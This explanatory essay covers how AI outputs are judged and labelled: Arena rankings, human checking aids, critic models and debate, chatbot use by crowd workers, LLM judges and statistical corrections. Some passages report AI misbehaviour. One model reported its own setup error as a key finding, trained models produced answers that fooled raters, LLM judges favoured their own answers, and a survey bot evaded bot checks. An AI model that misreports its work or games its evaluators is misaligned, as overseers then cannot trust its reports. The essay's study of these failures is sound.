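In August 2024, Arena's researchers introduced a ranking that adjusts for style. They expanded the Bradley–Terry formula to include differences between the two replies in length and in the use of headings, lists and bold text. Fitting the formula estimates how much each of these features affects votes and gives each model a score with those estimated effects removed.

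For example, suppose two models are equally good but one writes longer replies, and the extra length adds 0.25 to the exponent of the logistic function. The longer replies will win 56 percent of the votes, so the model that writes them would appear to lead by about 43 points. The adjustment removes this lead and leaves the two models tied.

Length had by far the largest effect of these features. After the adjustment, some small models fell, including GPT-4o mini, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This fits Karpathy's complaint, but the method can overcorrect. Raters may prefer a longer reply because it contains more useful information, and the formula treats useful detail and padding alike. It also adjusts only for measured features, so it doesn't remove the advantage of a short, confident falsehood.

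### Arena in 2026

Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks, because the customers of its paid evaluation service include AI developers. In June, Arena reported more than ten million monthly users and over 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that the evaluation service, launched in September 2025, had brought in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

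Arena also evaluates models by measures other than preference votes. In March, it published results for more than 80 models on questions with nonsensical premises. How often a model clearly objected to the premise varied widely, from 2 to 91 percent of questions.

Arena launched its Alignment Index in October. The index measures whether models take actions that users didn't request, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). A voter comparing two pleasant replies could easily miss these failures. OpenAI's models led the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

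### Helping people check

Giving annotators more time can help, but it is not always enough. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of people with no time limit. The judgments used to train one of their reward models also came from people without a time limit, yet training with that reward model still raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points. A reward model imitates careful judgments imperfectly, and training can favor answers that it scores too highly.

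Tools and sources help only if people use them well. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers could search the web but still missed most of the errors. In the study by Wen and colleagues, programmers could run any test they liked, but they mostly wrote simple ones, which the trained model's incorrect programs often passed.

A checklist is cheaper. Hosking and colleagues found that when workers looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely. The checklist makes people give more weight to the errors they notice, but doesn't necessarily help them notice more.

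Another approach is to have a language model point out possible errors. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people identified about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended this to code in 2024 with *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described each one, which gave the team known errors, much like test questions. The team then used RLHF to train a model to write critiques.

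People preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it sometimes reported nonexistent problems, which could mislead reviewers. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The model found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless.

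Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024, using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Two language models argued for opposing answers, and a person who couldn't read the full passage chose between them. People were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the passage nor the debate. When a single model argues for a wrong answer, there is no opponent to point out what it left out.

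What an AI assistant shows people also affects how well they use its help. Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that an assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but that they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. An annotator who accepts a confident critique without checking it makes the same mistake as one who accepts a confident answer.

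Wen and colleagues add that researchers have rarely tested these kinds of help on errors that are subtle and misleading. A critic that finds bugs a contractor inserted might do worse on bugs that people missed because they looked right.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can check answers that ordinary annotators can't, but they make mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and worked out the answers. Most of the problems would take a world expert about a day or less to solve.

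The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems. It had initially appeared to get several more wrong, but when the team consulted the experts about those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. The agent's answers all matched the corrected solutions.

Without that second look, the mistakes would have lowered the better solver's score. If three of the 50 reference answers were wrong, an agent that solved everything correctly would score 94 percent, while one that repeated the experts' mistakes would score 100. A developer who trained a model on such a key would reward it for giving those three wrong answers.

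The questions can also be at fault. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two prompts that hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept each convention the agents had chosen.

The experts could settle these disputes because they could redo the calculations step by step. But they had a reason to do so only when the agent disagreed with them, so if both had made the same error, no one would have noticed. The answers were hard to guess, which makes an accidental match unlikely, but two solvers can reach the same wrong number by misusing the same published formula. On one four-dimensional problem, two of the weaker agents used formulas from a paper about five dimensions without adapting them, and an expert in a hurry could make the same mistake.

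## Language models doing the annotators' work

Checking an answer properly takes time, so people who earn a fixed sum per task have a reason to let a language model do the work. Developers have a similar reason to ask the model themselves instead of hiring people. But a developer who buys labels from people may not find out that a model produced them.

### Workers who use chatbots

Amazon used to advertise Mechanical Turk as "artificial artificial intelligence", because people did work that seemed to come from a computer. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) added a third "artificial" in the title of their paper, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, for workers who passed the work on to a chatbot. In June 2023 they collected 46 summaries of medical abstracts from Mechanical Turk workers, at $1 each. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that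 workers had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed.

The classifier estimated the probability that each new summary came from a language model. It put 21 of them (46 percent) above a threshold of 50 percent, and 15 (33 percent) above 98 percent. Nearly every worker wrote only one summary, so Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers had used a language model. The confidence intervals for the two estimates together run from 20 to 61 percent because there were so few summaries. Keystroke records support the classifier, which at the stricter threshold flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

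The team chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Using a chatbot to choose between two short replies would save much less time, so the estimate probably doesn't carry over to simple preference comparisons. Annotators comparing two long research reports may be just as tempted to give the work to a chatbot.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023 (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). When the instructions didn't mention language models, about a third of the 168 workers appeared to use one. The team then tested different instructions and obstacles with 720 workers. The table shows the estimated share who used a language model.

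| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use one | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers directly not to use chatbots and making chatbots harder to use together cut estimated use by almost half. Asking them to use their "own words" had little effect. Self-reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it.

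The summaries that the classifier attributed to language models were better in that they kept 40 percent of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31 percent for the others, but they were also much more alike. A requester who just wants a good summary loses little when a worker uses a chatbot, apart from paying more than the chatbot would have cost. The problem is greater for someone studying how people summarise, because they don't get the human-written summaries they paid for.

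### Survey respondents that aren't people

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that completes whole surveys by itself. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, it evaded checks for automated respondents 99.8 percent of the time. Passing an attention check therefore no longer shows that a respondent is human. In his abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can't assume a coherent response came from a person.

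His experiment shows that such a program can work, but not how many people use one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study by Andrew Gordon and colleagues that tried to measure this with a detection tool made by Prolific. The tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, which closed later that year.

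Gordon and colleagues had first tested the tool on 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people, and it classified all of them correctly. But with only 124 people in the test, the tool could still wrongly flag up to about 2 percent of human respondents, so the few responses it flagged at the 12 companies might all have come from people. The test also used five known AI systems, so it is weaker evidence that the tool would catch a program built to avoid detection.

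Gordon suspects that the flagged responses came from older scripted bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots he tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood objects that Prolific paid for the study and has a financial stake in the result, and that outside researchers can't examine the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including Gordon, argue that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates separate risks.

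Human fraud may be a larger problem than AI for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman traced many seemingly automated responses to people abroad who knew little English and were filling out surveys for money. Those responses still make the data unreliable.

### When "human" labels come from a model

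Developers often buy human labels to check a model against something independent of it. Suppose a model's choices really match people's 70 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the annotators secretly copy their answers from a similar model, and those answers match 95 percent of the time, the developer will measure

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%.

The model then looks like a better substitute for people than it is.

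Combining several annotators' labels can make matters worse if some of the annotators use the same chatbot. Dawid and Skene's method may rate those annotators as the most reliable because they agree with one another so often.

Language models also distort opinion data. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared answers that people wrote before ChatGPT with answers from language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. A developer who used such answers to estimate how many people find a reply offensive could therefore underestimate both that number and how much people disagree.

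### From crowd workers to AI feedback

A requester who knows that a model is doing the work can at least measure how well the model performs. In an early comparison, Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers label tweets and news articles for features such as topic and stance. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers on average, and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of what a worker's label cost.

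Gilardi and colleagues treated trained annotators' labels as correct and counted only texts on which two annotators agreed, so the comparison left out the most ambiguous texts. ChatGPT also agreed with itself more often than people agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that its labels were accurate, because a model can consistently repeat the same mistake.

Anthropic had already replaced some of the raters in AI training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, describes the method, whose "constitution" is a short list of written principles.

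1. A model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer in light of one of the principles and rewrites it.
2. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The trained model writes two new replies to each prompt, and a language model chooses the one that fits a principle better.
4. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and continues as in RLHF.

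The method replaced human raters only for judging harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons made by the model with about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people. People still wrote the principles, and a badly worded principle can affect thousands of comparisons, while an annotator's mistake affects only one.

In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared a summarization model trained on AI feedback with one trained on human feedback. People preferred the first model's summaries to those from an earlier version 71 percent of the time, and the second model's 73 percent of the time. So the source of the feedback made little difference on a task where ordinary readers could judge the results.

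### Judges and rubrics

An LLM judge is a language model that labels, compares or rates outputs in place of a person. Developers use judges to produce training rewards and to test finished models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that judges are increasingly common in tests of medical AI, where OpenAI's models are the most popular choice.

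Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a language model checks each answer against them. The judge can reuse these criteria to mark any number of models without more work from the doctors. Lv and colleagues used their experts' comparisons of research reports to train a model to write the rubrics as well.

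A rubric covers only what its author thought of. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used rubrics to score AI systems on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low in an experiment, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge applying a criterion such as "states a clear finding" could have given GPT-6 Astra credit for this.

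Judges are also sensitive to presentation, as human raters are. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, in which changes to five features of presentation reversed judges' choices 28.6 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer judges may be more consistent. Developers can easily repeat the test on any judge by changing an answer's format, keeping its content, and counting how often the verdict changes.

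### Judges that prefer their own answers

Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). This matters for a developer who wants to use the same model to write and to mark.

Such a bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. They had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is two places.

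All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it slightly. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest a more ordinary explanation for many earlier results. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much the judge's votes changed.

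On a reading test, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5 percent chance of winning, which alone would suggest self-preference, but it gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance, about 41 percent. Llama 4 Scout did favour its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, about half of the reported biases were no longer statistically significant after they corrected for how the judge rated other models' wrong answers.

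Uncertainty can't fully explain the medical result, though. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. This would look like favouritism if its answers were weak and like harshness if they were strong, and the two would cancel out over all eight models. But every model's bias was positive. A likely reason is that a model that rates a certain treatment as best will both recommend it and reward answers that do the same, even if it doesn't recognise its own writing.

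Using a more capable model as the judge may not reduce its bias toward its own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Having the judge compare separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of giving one overall verdict reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

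A developer can also use judges from several companies and exclude any that wrote one of the answers. It may need to exclude related models too. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of text about images, found signs that models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured one another's output as well as their own.

### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

A language model judge can be useful despite its biases, since the annotators it would replace have biases too. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a statistical test for comparing the two in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The test needs at least three annotators and a modest set of items that they have all labelled.

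The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the rest. Suppose it leaves out Ana on a set of 100 items. The model and Ana do equally well on 80 items, the model does better on 8, and Ana does better on 12. Ties count for both, so the model scores 88 percent and Ana scores 92 percent.

The model is cheaper, so the test allows it to do slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 10 points when the annotators are crowd workers and 20 when they are experts, whose time costs more. The model is 4 points behind Ana. With 100 items, a true gap of more than 20 points is unlikely to produce this result by chance, but a true gap of more than 10 could. The model would therefore win against Ana if she were an expert, but not if she were a crowd worker. The developer repeats the comparison for every annotator, and the model passes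 if it wins against at least half of them.

The test measures agreement with people, so a model that shares their mistakes will do well. A model that always gives the majority's answer will also do well, even if the developer wanted to know the minority's views. And if some of the annotators secretly used a chatbot, the model may pass by agreeing with another model.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

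A model that fails the test can still save work if people measure its mistakes. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 100,000 chatbot replies people would approve. A model labels all of them and approves 70 percent. People then label a random sample of 500. In that sample, the model approved 40 replies that people rejected and rejected 10 that people approved, so it overstates approval by 30 in 500, or 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 70 − 6, or 64 percent.

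Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

average model label on all N items + average of (human label − model label) on the n checked items,

and the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(variance of the model's labels / N + variance of the differences / n).

In the example, the first variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The model and the people disagree on 10 percent of the sample, so the second variance is 0.10 − 0.06², or about 0.096.

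| Labels used | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 70% | ±0.3 points |
| 500 human labels only | 64% | ±4.2 points |
| Both | 64% | ±2.7 points |

The model's labels alone give a very precise but wrong estimate. Combining them with the human labels gives an estimate as precise as one from about 1,200 human labels. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so labelling another million replies with the model would hardly help. Having people check 2,000 replies instead of 500 would cut the margin of error to about 1.4 points.

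The gain depends on how often the model and the people disagree, not on the size of the correction. If the model wrongly approved 90 of the 500 replies and wrongly rejected 60, it would still overstate approval by 6 points, but the margin of error would be 4.8 points, wider than if the model's labels were ignored. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable.

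The correction adjusts the total, not the individual labels. In the first example, about 8,000 of the 100,000 replies still have a wrong "approve" label and about 2,000 a wrong "reject". That doesn't matter for reporting an approval rate, but it does for training a reward model on the labels. The overall correction may also be wrong for a particular group. If 5 percent of the replies are in Swahili, the sample will contain only about 25 of them, too few to show whether the model labels Swahili replies less accurately.

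### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A developer can improve individual labels by having a model label the easy items and sending the rest to people. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues did this in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) for simulated robot arms that learn tasks such as opening a door. As in RLHF, the robot learns from comparisons, each between two short recordings of its movements.

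Their system, ROVED, starts with a small, fast model that scores how well each picture matches a description of the task. It labels the recording with the higher total score as the better one. ROVED then compares this label with the prediction of the reward model it is training. If they roughly agree, it keeps the label. If they conflict very strongly, it treats the label as wrong and reverses it. Comparisons in between go to an "oracle", up to a fixed limit, and the oracle's answers are also used to improve the small model.

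ROVED matched the performance of an earlier method with 50 to 80 percent fewer labels from its oracle, an expensive source that can be a person or a larger AI model. When Ghosh and colleagues reused the improved small model on related tasks, the total reduction was 75 to 90 percent. Because the oracle can be an AI model, these results aren't direct evidence about human annotators. Robot tasks also have a clear goal, unlike many of the questions people ask a chatbot.

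This approach misses the mistakes that a model makes confidently. If a model is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 comparisons and right on 95 percent of those, it makes 400 mistakes that no person will see. Like human annotators' mistakes, these do the most harm if they mostly favour the same thing, such as long replies.

The developer can look for such patterns by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases. A sample of 500 would contain about 25 of these mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points and to notice a common cause. The uncertain cases can't replace this sample because they are harder and would make the model look worse than it is.

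### What people are still needed for

A developer whose models do nearly all the labelling still needs people to write the principles and rubrics and to decide what counts as a mistake. It also needs people to label a random sample, to measure the judge model's errors, and to label a new sample whenever the judge or the type of question changes. A judge that accurately assessed last year's model may miss the errors that remain in this year's.

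Some questions are about people themselves, such as what share of listeners would find a quoted lyric offensive. A model may predict that share well, but only listeners' own answers can show whether it has. For the same reason, a developer that wants a representative group to decide a contested question can't substitute a model for the group.

Each label that people still provide will probably cost more than human labels did before. When a model takes the easy items, people get the difficult ones, which take longer and produce more disagreement. A developer that keeps paying the old rate per item in effect cuts its annotators' pay and gives them another reason to use a chatbot for the work. The developer also has to pay to make sure the labels come from people, since that is now what makes them valuable.
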